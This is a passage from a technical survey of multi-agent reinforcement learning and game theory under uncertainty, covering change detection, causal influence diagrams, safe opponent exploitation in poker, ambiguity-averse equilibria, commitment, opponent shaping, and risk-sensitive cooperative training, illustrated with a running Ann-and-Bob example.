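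Danino and Shimkin instead use kurtosis, which is high when a few of the estimates lie far from the rest. Kurtosis rose by only 3.9% in the same test. On four tasks, their method scored 0.11 to 0.14 higher with kurtosis than with variance. Exploring by variance was slightly worse than leaving out this kind of exploration.

### Telling a changed partner from a changed world

Many methods for detecting change look only at rewards. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) infers changes in the environment's dynamics from changes in the rewards. This is reasonable for a single agent with a fixed policy, but if Bob is present, a change in his behaviour can alter the rewards in the same way.

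*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tested reward-based detection on a team of two. A speaker sees the colour of a target and sends a message, which a listener uses to find the target. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the colours or the target that earned the reward. Their detector smooths the team's returns, measures how sharply they vary, and raises an alarm when recent variation differs from earlier variation.

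| Signal | Average delay in episodes | Average false alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed returns, then variation | 251 and 262 | 11 and 8 |
| Smoothed returns only | 104 and 52 | about 300 |
| Raw returns | missed the change in two of three runs | almost none |

The paired figures are for the change of reward and the change of colours. Even the best-balanced detector shows only that something has changed, which is also all Ann can tell from her success rate alone.

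Methods designed for opponents that change policy often use the opponent's actions to detect the change. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes DriftER, which learns a model to predict the opponent's actions and infers a switch when its prediction errors increase. Policy reuse methods store known opponent policies with a good response to each, so the agent can change its response without learning a new one. One such method, BPR+, uses rewards to detect a switch. Its successor, DPN-BPR+, uses both rewards and behaviour, according to *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) uses observed actions alone, because rewards can be unreliable in tasks that don't divide into episodes.

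All of these methods need the opponent to keep the same policy for a while. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), detection became less accurate when the opponent changed policy more often. The agent needed several episodes to recognise a change, and by then the opponent might have changed again.

Ann can combine the two kinds of signal by separately tracking her errors in predicting Bob's action in each situation and her errors in predicting the result once she knows what everyone did.

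| Errors about Bob's actions | Errors about results, given all actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Steady | Bob's policy has changed |
| Steady | Rise | The world has changed |
| Rise | Rise | The world has changed and Bob has reacted, or both changed separately |

This requires her to see his actions and to know what he saw. If his sensor is failing, he may act differently in what looks to her like the same situation, even though his policy is unchanged. She should also record when each change happened, because a change in the world that comes just before a change in Bob may have caused it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends describing any change by what changed, how it unfolds and what evidence of it the agent gets.

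Some changes leave no evidence in ordinary data. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a weakened joint that its current task doesn't use. The robot's observations have the same distribution as before, so no passive detector can find the fault, however long it runs. Their method tests chosen parts with short movements. It keeps its belief about which part has changed separate from its estimate of how much that part has weakened, and they prove that errors in the estimate cannot affect the belief.

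Ann could use the same order, asking first whether Bob or the equipment is causing the trouble and then how bad it is. But Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one part has changed, and a change in the equipment may well cause Bob to change too. A change in Bob can also be hidden. If he stops forgiving defections while Ann is cooperating every time, his moves stay the same, and she can find out only by defecting or by seeing how he treats someone else.

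### Separate causes for policies and chance

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In a graph of the joint project, arrows run from Bob's contribution and the equipment to the project's success. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) notes that an ordinary causal graph does not distinguish decisions from chance events. *Multi-agent influence diagrams* use different kinds of node for decisions, chance events and payoffs.

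*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives each decision an extra node for the rule behind it, and each chance variable an extra node for its probabilities. In the project, one of these nodes holds Bob's rule, which determines q, and another holds s. Arrows can run into Bob's rule from s, the payoffs and Ann's rule, since he may take all of these into account when he chooses it. Games therefore break the usual assumption in ordinary causal models that the mechanisms behind different variables are independent of one another.

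The extra nodes let Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. Agents learn of a *pre-policy* intervention before they choose their rules, so they can adapt to it. A *post-policy* intervention comes after they have chosen, and they keep the same rules.

A version of the project with invented payoffs shows how much this can matter. Bob gains 10 euros from a success, and contributing to a project costs him between 0 and 10 euros, with every amount equally likely. He knows s and contributes whenever his expected gain, 10s, is more than his cost, so q equals s. If the success rate is 0.5, q and s are both 0.71. If Ann secretly installs perfect equipment, q stays the same and the success rate rises to 0.71. If she tells Bob first, q rises to 1 and every project succeeds.

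A secret swap thus measures the equipment's own contribution, while an announced one measures the effect of buying it. If Ann used the announced swap to explain past failures, she would blame the equipment for all of them, even though Bob had failed to contribute in 29% of projects.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a worker who may be hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and a firm whose hiring system sees only whether the worker went to university. If someone forces the worker to go without the system taking this into account, its hiring rule stays the same, and the worker's expected payoff is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on which equilibrium they were in. If a lottery decides who goes and the firm knows this, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work. The system's best rule is then to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. (Only half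 the workers go to university under the lottery, so the hiring rule isn't the only difference.)

The analyst has to supply the graph and an assumption about how the agents choose their rules, for instance that each plays a best response. If several equilibria fit that assumption, the model gives a set of answers. Ann can use the model to find which experiment would distinguish two explanations, but she still has to run it.

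### Doubt that looks like unwillingness

Experiments with learning agents have shown how uncertainty about the world can change their behaviour towards others. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents that met in pairs to play a public goods game. Each player has four coins and either contributes them all or keeps them. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor f and splits the result equally, so a player who contributes gives up four coins and gets back 2f from them.

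A player therefore gains by contributing when f is above 2. Between 1 and 2, the players have mixed motives, because they would do best if both contributed but each gains by keeping the coins. Below 1, keeping the coins is best for everyone. In some runs the agents saw f exactly, and in others they saw it with random noise (standard deviation 2).

| f | Type of game | Cooperation when agents see f exactly | Cooperation with noise |
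|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Competitive | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | Boundary | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | Mixed motives | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 3.5 | Cooperative | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The falls in the cooperative and mixed-motive games were statistically significant, but the small rises in the other two were not. An observer who knew that f was 3.5 but didn't know that the agents saw it inaccurately could easily conclude that they were unwilling to cooperate, even though cooperating was in each agent's own interest.

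Noise explains only part of the drop. During training, f was equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 3.5. A self-interested agent making the best use of each reading would contribute whenever the reading was above 2, which happens 77% of the time when f is 3.5. The trained agents contributed only 40% of the time, so they had also failed to learn to use their readings well.

Orzan and colleagues tried remedies that targeted the agents' incentives. One added a reward based on how well an agent would do against itself. With noise, it raised cooperation from 0.40 to 0.78 in the cooperative game and from 0.16 to 0.45 in the mixed-motive one. But it also raised cooperation from 0.09 to 0.31 in the competitive game, where contributing makes both players worse off. More accurate readings of f would address the cause more directly. They would also be a good way to test an apparently unwilling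 partner. If Bob contributes more once he has accurate readings, uncertainty about the world was probably holding him back.

Some kinds of uncertainty about the world don't have this effect. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) reviews experiments in which people cooperated less when they were unsure how large a shared resource was, but more when unsure how many others were in the group. In its own experiment, people also cooperated more when they didn't know their place in the order of play.

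### The cost of testing a partner

Running the equipment alone takes Ann some time but won't change how well it works unless she damages it, whereas testing Bob may change how he treats her. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, list four effects that an agent should weigh when choosing an action: the immediate reward, what it learns about the world, what it learns about the others' strategies, and how the others will behave in future. An agent on its own has only the first two to consider.

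In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4. Ann has 100 rounds to play with Bob, who has always cooperated. He may be harmless and cooperate whatever she does, or he may be unforgiving and defect forever after her first defection, a policy called *grim trigger*. If she never tests him, she gets 300 in either case. If she defects in the first round and then plays her best response to what she learns, she gets 400 from a harmless Bob and 4 + 99 = 103 from an unforgiving one. Testing him raises her expected total only if she is already more than 66% sure that he is harmless. If Bob played tit for tat, a single defection followed by a return to cooperation would lower her total by only 2.

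Testing can still improve an agent's results. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that an agent that modelled its rivals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did significantly better when it explored their behaviour.

Sometimes Ann can't avoid a test. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a game with two possible Bobs. One works with her, for a payoff of 2 per round, as long as she always plays A, and the other does so as long as she always plays B. If she ever makes the wrong choice, Bob switches permanently to a safe action that pays 1. Her first move is bound to be wrong for one of the two Bobs. The best average she can guarantee is 1.5, by picking A or B at random and sticking with it.

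Learning is safer with partners that Loftin and Oliehoek call *flexible*. If Bob is flexible, Ann can get a good estimate of an action's long-run payoff by trying it for a fixed length of time, whatever she did before. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that if he isn't, then in some games no learning method can guarantee her as much as the best fixed action would have earned, even if he would eventually adapt to any action she kept to. This is because he can keep lengthening the time she must commit to an action before his behaviour settles.

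Even an ordinary learner can be inflexible. If Bob uses fictitious play and Ann has played A for a thousand rounds, she must play B for more than a thousand rounds before he switches to B. If she tried B for only 500 rounds, he would still be playing A, so she would gain nothing and could wrongly conclude that he will never cooperate on B.

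## Choosing an action when the belief about the other agent may be wrong

Ann often has to act before she can test Bob. Suppose that in the stag hunt, her model of Bob gives a probability of 0.8 that he plays R. Playing R is then worth 5 + 20 × 0.8 = 21 euros to her, and playing L is worth 20 − 5 × 0.8 = 16. Her best response to the model is R, but if the model is wrong and Bob plays L, she gets only 5.

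### Putting weight on the worst case

Ann can hedge by giving weight 1 − e to the model's prediction and weight e to the worst that could happen. The worst outcome of R is 5, when Bob plays L, and the worst outcome of L is 15, when he plays R. The hedged values are

R: 21(1 − e) + 5e = 21 − 16e

L: 16(1 − e) + 15e = 16 − e

They are equal when 15e = 5, so L becomes better once e exceeds 1/3.

She can do better still by randomising, provided Bob can't see the result of her draw before he chooses. If she plays R with probability x, she averages 20 − 15x when he plays L and 15 + 10x when he plays R. At x = 0.2 both are 17, and no other x guarantees as much. If the model is right, she averages 16 + 5x. For x above 0.2 the worst case is Bob's L, so the hedged value is

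(1 − e)(16 + 5x) + e(20 − 15x) = 16 + 4e + (5 − 20e)x.

When e is below 1/4, this sum rises with x, so she plays R every time. When e is above 1/4, it falls with x, so she plays R only one time in five. She never plays R less often than that, because below one in five the worst case is Bob playing R, and both parts of the sum then rise with x.

| Ann's policy | If the model is right | Guaranteed | Hedged value at e = 0.2 | Hedged value at e = 0.3 |
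|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always R | 21 | 5 | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| R one time in five | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Always L | 16 | 15 | 15.8 | 15.7 |

With a fixed e, she chooses one extreme or the other, but a limit on losses allows compromises. If she accepts a guarantee of 14 instead of 17, she can raise x to 0.4, which is worth 18 if the model is right. Game theorists call a policy *ε-safe* if its worst case is at most ε below the best possible guarantee, so this policy is 3-safe.

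### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, applied this trade-off to poker. They imagined a player who has a model of a rival program but suspects that its designer has since improved it. In a *restricted Nash response*, the agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as he can. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the calculation as a game with a hidden draw:

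1. With probability p, the players enter a copy of the game in which the model makes the opponent's moves.
2. With probability 1 − p, they enter an ordinary copy, in which the opponent chooses freely.
3. Only the opponent knows which copy they are in.
4. The agent solves this larger game for an equilibrium and plays its own part of it.

Two-player poker is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A free opponent therefore does whatever is worst for the agent, and 1 − p plays the same role as e.

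Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any policy with an equally good worst case. The restricted response has the highest weighted total of earnings against the model and earnings in the worst case. A policy that earned more against the model, with a worst case at least as good, would have a higher total.

They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. For each of seven programs, they built a model, typically from five million hands, and computed two responses to it. One was a full best response. The other was a restricted response, with p chosen so that its worst-case loss was about 100 units per hand. (A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750.)

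| | Full best response | Restricted response | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings against A60, using its own model | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
| Winnings against A80, using its own model | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| Winnings against PsOpti4, using its own model | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| Average against all eight programs | −148 to 3 | 43 to 78 | 56 |

The last row gives the range across the seven responses of each kind. The full best response to A60 lost 701 units per hand to A80, itself a weak program. That is almost as much as it would have lost by folding every hand.

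Johanson and colleagues also built a player that chose among four of these responses based on its results. It beat two unfamiliar competition programs by more than the near-equilibrium program did, but a version that used full best responses did poorly against them. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* notes that the method needs many observations and can fit the model too closely. A 2009 successor, data biased response, addresses this and can use a different p in each situation.

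### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A model can also be wrong because the opponent has deliberately misled the agent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent who plays one way at first, waits for the agent to exploit it, and then exploits the agent's response. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, developed algorithms that cannot lose on average from such a trick. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the opponent's *gifts* limit how much these algorithms risk. A gift is a move that earns the opponent less than he could have earned against the agent's equilibrium policy.

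Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies for 1 euro, and Ann wins if the coins match. Bob may also concede a round by paying her 40 cents. If she plays heads half the time, she averages 0 against heads or tails, so each concession is a gift of 40 cents. One of the algorithms then works as follows:

1. Ann keeps a running total k, which starts at 0.
2. In each round, she plays the best response to her model of Bob among the policies that lose at most k on average, whatever he does.
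3. After his move, she adds to k what her policy earns on average against that move, minus the value of the game (here 0).

After one concession, k is 0.4, and she can play heads with probability 0.7. k then rises to 0.8 if Bob plays heads and drops to 0 if he plays tails. Because k counts average earnings, she never stakes money that she won by luck. In a more cautious version, she waits until k covers the most she could lose by playing a full best response, which takes three concessions here.

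Either way, Ann's expected total over the match is at least what the equilibrium policy guarantees. But in ordinary matching pennies, Bob can't make a gift, because both of his moves are best responses when Ann plays heads and tails with equal probability. She therefore can't safely exploit him, even if he always plays heads.

Jeary and Turrini report successful applications in small two-player games with hidden information, but note that the algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for full-sized no-limit poker. Their own versions guarantee only that the agent never does worse than the worst case of the policy it started with. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise argue that the traditional standard is too strict, because policies computed for large games may be exploitable anyway.

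### Newer methods and their limits

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, showed that an agent can exploit an opponent without relying on gifts if it accepts a small, fixed loss. Their algorithm mixes a safe policy with a learning algorithm that starts with very little weight. Each time the safe policy looks clearly worse than some alternative, the learning algorithm restarts with twice the weight. The agent's expected total loss relative to the safe policy is at most the difference between the best and worst payoffs of a single round, however long the match lasts. Against an exploitable opponent whose strategy doesn't change, its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

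The guarantee requires a safe policy that gives every action at least some minimum probability. In matching pennies, choosing heads and tails with equal probability is such a policy. Ann can therefore exploit Bob if he always plays heads, but she takes a small risk that Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms avoid.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check each finished policy before the agent uses it. Their agent starts with an equilibrium policy and then does the following:

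1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
2. It accepts a deviation from equilibrium only when a confidence interval clearly excludes the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation in that interval.
3. It computes restricted responses to this cautious model for several values of p.
4. It calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each complete policy, and plays only a policy that stays within a set budget.

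A bad model can reduce the agent's gains but can't make the worst case exceed the budget. Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, with 24 flawed opponents, 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain in the last fifth of the hands | Largest worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
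| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

In another test, the opponent showed a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it. This cost the agent 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

Gathering evidence is the slow part. When opponents' flaws were spread over many decisions, the agent acted on them against only 1 of 12 opponents after 800 hands and 7 of 12 after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made mistakes worth about 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect player, but these came up in rare situations, and the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands. The method also requires a game small enough to calculate the worst case exactly.

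*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) extends this kind of limit to probes, which are moves an agent makes partly to gain information. The worst case of every policy the agent plays, including one that probes, must be within a fixed margin of the starting policy's worst case.

### What ambiguity does in games

Economists arrived at similar calculations by asking how people choose when they don't know the probabilities. In *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a decision maker considers a set of probabilities, values each action by its lowest average payoff over the set, and picks the action with the highest value. If Ann thinks that q lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, R is worth at least 15 and L at least 15.5. She therefore plays L if she can't randomise, even though at the midpoint of 0.7 R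 is worth 19 and L only 16.5.

In a related theory, the weights on events don't have to add up to one. Suppose Ann gives weight 0.6 to Bob playing R and 0.15 to him playing L. The missing 0.25 expresses her lack of confidence, and she assigns it to the worst outcome of whichever action she is considering:

R: 0.6 × 25 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 17

L: 0.6 × 15 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.25 × 15 = 15.75

These are the hedged values from the start of the section with e = 0.25. Maxmin expected utility gives the same values if q can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.85. The missing weight counts as a chance of L when she considers R and as a chance of R when she considers L, so no single probability could give both values.

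Randomising creates a difficulty for both theories. Suppose e is 0.5, so Ann decides to play R one time in five, and her draw comes up R. R then has a hedged value of 13 and L has 15.5, so she would prefer to ignore the draw. But if she always does this, she always plays L, and her guarantee falls from 17 to 15. A developer can avoid this by writing a program that always plays the action it draws.

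The economists Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey put weights of this kind into equilibrium theory. Each player expects the other's equilibrium action, but only with confidence 1 − e. In the running games, a player with belief q and doubt e takes the wide gamble only if q is above

0.6 + 0.4e/(1 − e).

In the stag hunt, where the players' actions reinforce each other, enough doubt can eliminate the better equilibrium. At e = 0.2, a player must be at least 70% sure that the other will choose R before choosing R too. Above e = 0.5, even a player who expects R for certain chooses L, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one where both choose L, which confirms each player's caution.

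In the entry game, the players' actions offset each other, so the effect of doubt is partly self-correcting. In a large group that meets in random pairs, raising e from 0 to 0.2 increases the share of players choosing R, the narrow gamble, from 60% to 70%. The average payoff rises slightly, from 17 to 17.25. A player without this doubt could take advantage of the others' caution by choosing L, which now yields 19 on average, compared with 16.5 for R.

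In 2002, Eichberger and Kelsey derived a more general pattern for contributions to a shared good. If contributions reinforce one another, doubt about what others will do lowers them. If one person's contribution can replace another's, doubt raises them, because everyone fears the others will give too little. The effects reverse when a higher action harms the others. For example, a firm that fears its rival will produce a lot may cut its own output, which keeps prices up.

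The theories do not specify the size of e. It may differ between people, and experiments can measure this. A developer could train an agent with different levels of caution about its partner and about the stag.

### Why the worst case can mislead with partners

Planning for the worst case makes sense against a strong rival in a zero-sum game, because such a rival wins by hurting Ann. In the stag hunt, the worst response to her R is Bob's L, but he would lose 10 euros by choosing it. If both players choose the single action with the best worst case, both play L and get 20 euros each, instead of the 25 they would get if both played R. If both use the mixture of L and R with the best guarantee, they average only 17 each. The mixture protects Ann when Bob plays L, but it also stops her from benefiting when he plays R.

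The argument rules out treating a partner as an enemy merely because the model of him is uncertain. It doesn't show that caution with partners is always a mistake. If Bob does play L, R costs Ann 15 euros. *Competitive Safety Analysis* shows that in several classic computer-science settings, an agent can guarantee itself as much as it would get in an equilibrium. This is also true of the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, which also pays 17 on average but doesn't guarantee it.

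A better hedge for partners is to assume that Bob follows his own interests when he doesn't follow the model. The restricted Nash response does this when the game isn't zero-sum, but it may then give two answers. If Ann plays R, a Bob who isn't following the model also plays R, so q is 0.8p + (1 − p). This is at least 0.8, so R is right for every p. If she plays L, he plays L too and q is 0.8p, so L is also a consistent answer when p is 0.75 or less.

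Damer and Gini proposed a method called *restricted Stackelberg response with safety* for such games. A Stackelberg leader chooses first, and the other player responds to that choice. If Ann counts on Bob to respond to her policy, she has a reason to pick R. She also sets a safety margin that limits how far her worst case may fall.

In the stag hunt, a small margin would defeat the purpose. Bob has reason to play R only if Ann plays it with probability at least 0.6, which lowers her worst case from the guaranteed 17 euros to at most 11. If she accepts a drop of less than 6 euros, she has to play R with probability below 0.6, and Bob will choose L if he responds to her policy.

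### Messages and commitments

Ann can also try to change what Bob will do, which would be pointless with a machine that picks its move at random. Suppose she tells him that she will play R. He should ask whether she would want him to believe this even if she were planning to play L. In the running stag hunt she wouldn't, because by playing L she would get 20 if he played L and only 15 if he played R, so her message is credible.

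Now suppose that a player who chooses L gets 22 when the other plays R, perhaps because a lone hare hunter catches more hares. Both players still do best when both play R, but Ann would want Bob to play R whatever she planned to play herself. She would send the same message in either case, so Bob learns little from it. Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990.

A commitment is stronger than a message because it removes the other options. For instance, Ann could hand the decision to a program that Bob can inspect and she can't change. If he sees that the program plays R, his best response is R in either version of the game.

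| Game | Message before play | Visible commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Helps if a player who plans L would not want the other to play R | Committing to R gives both players 25 |
| Entry game | Helps if only one player speaks, since both may announce L | The first to commit to L gets 25, but if both do so at once they get 5 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | A promise to cooperate is empty, because each player wants the other to cooperate in any case | Committing to a fixed action doesn't help, but committing to cooperate only if the other does can |
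| Matching pennies | A truthful message lets the other player win | Committing to one side loses, while committing to a fair coin costs nothing |

Commitment works only if Bob sees it in time, believes it and responds in his own interest. If he misses it and plays L, Ann gets only 5 euros. If rivals in the entry game know that Ann always best-responds, they can also commit to L first and leave her with 20 instead of 25.

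Uncertainty about the world also makes commitment riskier. Let w again be the probability that the stag is there. If Ann commits to R before either player knows whether it is, Bob follows as long as w is above 0.5, and each expects a payoff of 5 + 20w. If both had played L, each would have received 20, which is more than 5 + 20w when w is below 0.75. So when w is between 0.5 and 0.75, Ann's commitment leads Bob to play R, and both expect less than if they had played L.

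### Influencing how another agent learns

If Bob learns from experience, Ann can influence his future policy as well as his next move. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, suppose she always defects after he defects, and cooperates with probability a after he cooperates. He gains 1 in the current round by defecting, whatever she does, but gains 3a on average in the next round by cooperating. If he cares about later rounds almost as much as the current one, he learns to cooperate once a is above 1/3. At a = 0.4, he then averages 1.2 per round and she averages 3.6, more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such policies in 2012 and called them *extortion*.

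*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for agents to discover such policies by trial and error. A policy gradient method makes an action more likely when good rewards follow it. An ordinary learner, called *naive* in the paper, credits each action only with rewards in the same episode of play, while a *learning-aware* agent also credits the action with its effect on what the other agent learns.

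In their set-up, the two agents play B games in parallel, and the naive learner updates its policy after each episode using all B games. The learning-aware agent remembers many episodes and updates only at the end of the whole series. It credits an action in one game with

(1/B) × (its remaining reward in this episode of this game + its rewards in all later episodes of all B games).

The sum includes the later rewards from all the games because one action affects the naive learner's next update, which changes its behaviour in every game. That effect is small when B is large, so the method adds up the resulting policy changes across the games instead of averaging them. Unlike LOLA, a 2018 method that calculates how the opponent's policy will change, this method doesn't need access to the opponent's parameters.

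In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the results depended on who was learning:

- **A learning-aware agent with naive learners:** it learned to extort them, even when it started out always defecting.
- **Two agents that had learned extortion, playing each other:** both became more cooperative, because each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating.
- **A mixed group of both kinds:** the learning-aware agents cooperated with one another and extorted the naive ones.
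- **A group of learning-aware agents only:** they stayed stuck in mutual defection, because none of them could watch a partner learn between episodes.

Shaping doesn't always harm its targets. In another game, two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a river, and each player can temporarily freeze the other. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and less of the freezing, but the naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

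In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can become open to this influence without parameter updates. They trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against other learning agents and half against random fixed policies. The agents learned to identify an opponent and adapt to it within a single episode. A new agent trained against one of these agents learned to extort it. When learning agents trained together in the mixed pool, the pressure they put on each other led them to cooperate. They defected instead if the researchers removed the fixed policies or told them who their opponent was.

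Language models can shape one another too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, to play repeated games. In the baseline, both copies were naive learners. In the other condition, one copy was a shaper, which saw a summary of all earlier play and updated its policy only after the other copy had updated five times.

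| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, 90% of the baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare, while every run with a shaper ended with both hunting stag. The same technique solved a coordination problem in this game but let the shaper exploit its opponent in the others. The agents could only name an action, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could influence each other in conversation.

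Shaping helps only if the other agent keeps learning and the two meet enough times, and it can be hard to compute. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) gives an algorithm that gets a higher payoff than the game's value in zero-sum games against a common type of learner. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for games that aren't zero-sum can get arbitrarily close to the best plan against a learner that best-responds to past play.

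A learner can protect itself by setting a minimum payoff, as the poker methods do. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the exploited model ended up with 0.10 per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it 1. A rule that made it defect whenever its average fell below 1 would have prevented most of that loss and still let it cooperate with a partner that cooperated.

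## Training agents for unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar environments

So far, Ann has decided how cautious to be when she meets Bob. A developer can also prepare an agent during training, without knowing whom it will meet or where. What an agent learns through reinforcement learning depends on its training partners and environments, and on how it values uncertain outcomes.

### Optimism about teammates, neutrality about the world

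An agent's *return* is the total reward it collects from some point onwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average return of each action. *Distributional* methods estimate the possible returns and their probabilities, usually through quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the lowest value that the return stays at or below at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the stag is there with probability 0.9 and Bob, who is still learning, picks L or R at random. If Ann plays R, her return is 25 with probability 0.45 and 5 otherwise. Her average return is 14, the median (the 0.5 quantile) is 5, and the 0.9 quantile is 25.

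A *risk level* determines which quantiles the agent uses to compare actions. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of an action as the average of its quantiles between two limits, α and β. Limits of 0 and 1 give the ordinary average, so the agent is risk-neutral. Limits of 0.75 and 1 include only the best quarter of outcomes, which makes the agent optimistic. Low limits make it cautious.

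With a single return distribution, Ann can't be optimistic about Bob without also being optimistic about the stag. The table compares three ways of valuing her actions while Bob still plays at random.

| What Ann counts | Stag there with probability 0.9 | Stag there with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all returns | R 14, L 17.5: she plays L | R 8, L 17.5: she plays L |
| The best tenth of all returns | R 25, L 20: she plays R | R 25, L 20: she plays R |
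| Bob's most helpful move, averaged over the stag | R 23, L 20: she plays R | R 11, L 20: she plays L |

If Ann and Bob learn together, their best plan is for both to play R in the first case, which gives them an average of 23 each, and for both to play L in the second, which gives them 20 each. Only the last row leads to both plans.

*Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces DRIMA, a method that sets separate risk levels for teammates and the environment. It can be optimistic about teammates, who can adapt for the good of the team, and closer to neutral about the environment, which does not adapt.

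DRIMA uses two connected estimates of the return during training:

1. One network sees the full state and the whole team's actions. It learns the return distribution of each joint action, using the risk level for the environment. The team's current actions are inputs, so they don't add to the spread of this distribution.
2. Each agent's own network sees only that agent's observations and past actions. A further network combines the agents' values, using the risk level for teammates, and training guides the combined value with the first estimate.

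After training, each agent needs only its own network to act.

Son and colleagues tested DRIMA on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from a strategy game. As *SMACv2* (2022) explains, each agent controls one unit, sees only part of the battlefield and has no explicit way to communicate. In one battle, three long-range units must keep retreating from five close-range attackers while shooting at them. If one of the three stands and fights alone, the plan may fail, so the value of retreating depends heavily on what the others do.

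Son and colleagues' slides divide the tests into four kinds. DRIMA made large gains when agents explored a lot during training, and when the rewards made them likely to settle for a poor team policy. It also stayed effective when some teammates acted randomly or adversarially at test time. In the standard battles, it generally learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier methods, but those methods also had the least difficulty with these tests.

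*RiskQ* (2023) later proved that DRIMA doesn't guarantee that the agents' separate choices add up to the best joint action, even at a neutral risk level. Oh and colleagues also found that optimism works better as a phase of training than permanently. In their one-step game, the team earns the maximum reward of 8 only if every agent picks the first of three actions, which has the lowest average value (−56, against −30 and −26). Agents that explored at random ended up with a reward of 5, while optimistic agents reached 8 more often.

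In a longer game, two predators earned 10 for catching prey together, and a predator that caught prey alone lost 2. Neutral predators learned to avoid the penalty but not to hunt together, and predators that stayed optimistic sometimes did even worse. Oh and colleagues solved the task by making the predators optimistic at first and gradually shifting them to neutral. In StarCraft, DRIMA learned faster and won more often in most battles with such a schedule than with a constant risk level.

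Optimism therefore seems most useful while teammates are still learning together, because each agent's willingness to try R gives the others a reason to try it too. Optimism is riskier with an unfamiliar partner, who may not adapt at all.

### Robust Markov games

In its standard use, DRIMA makes agents neutral about the world, whereas *robust Markov games* make them cautious about the world and neutral about the other players. A Markov game lasts many steps, and at each step the players' actions and chance determine the next state. In the robust version, each player has a *nominal* model of the transitions, for instance from a simulator, and a set of alternative models close to it. The player evaluates each policy by its worst result under any model in the set.

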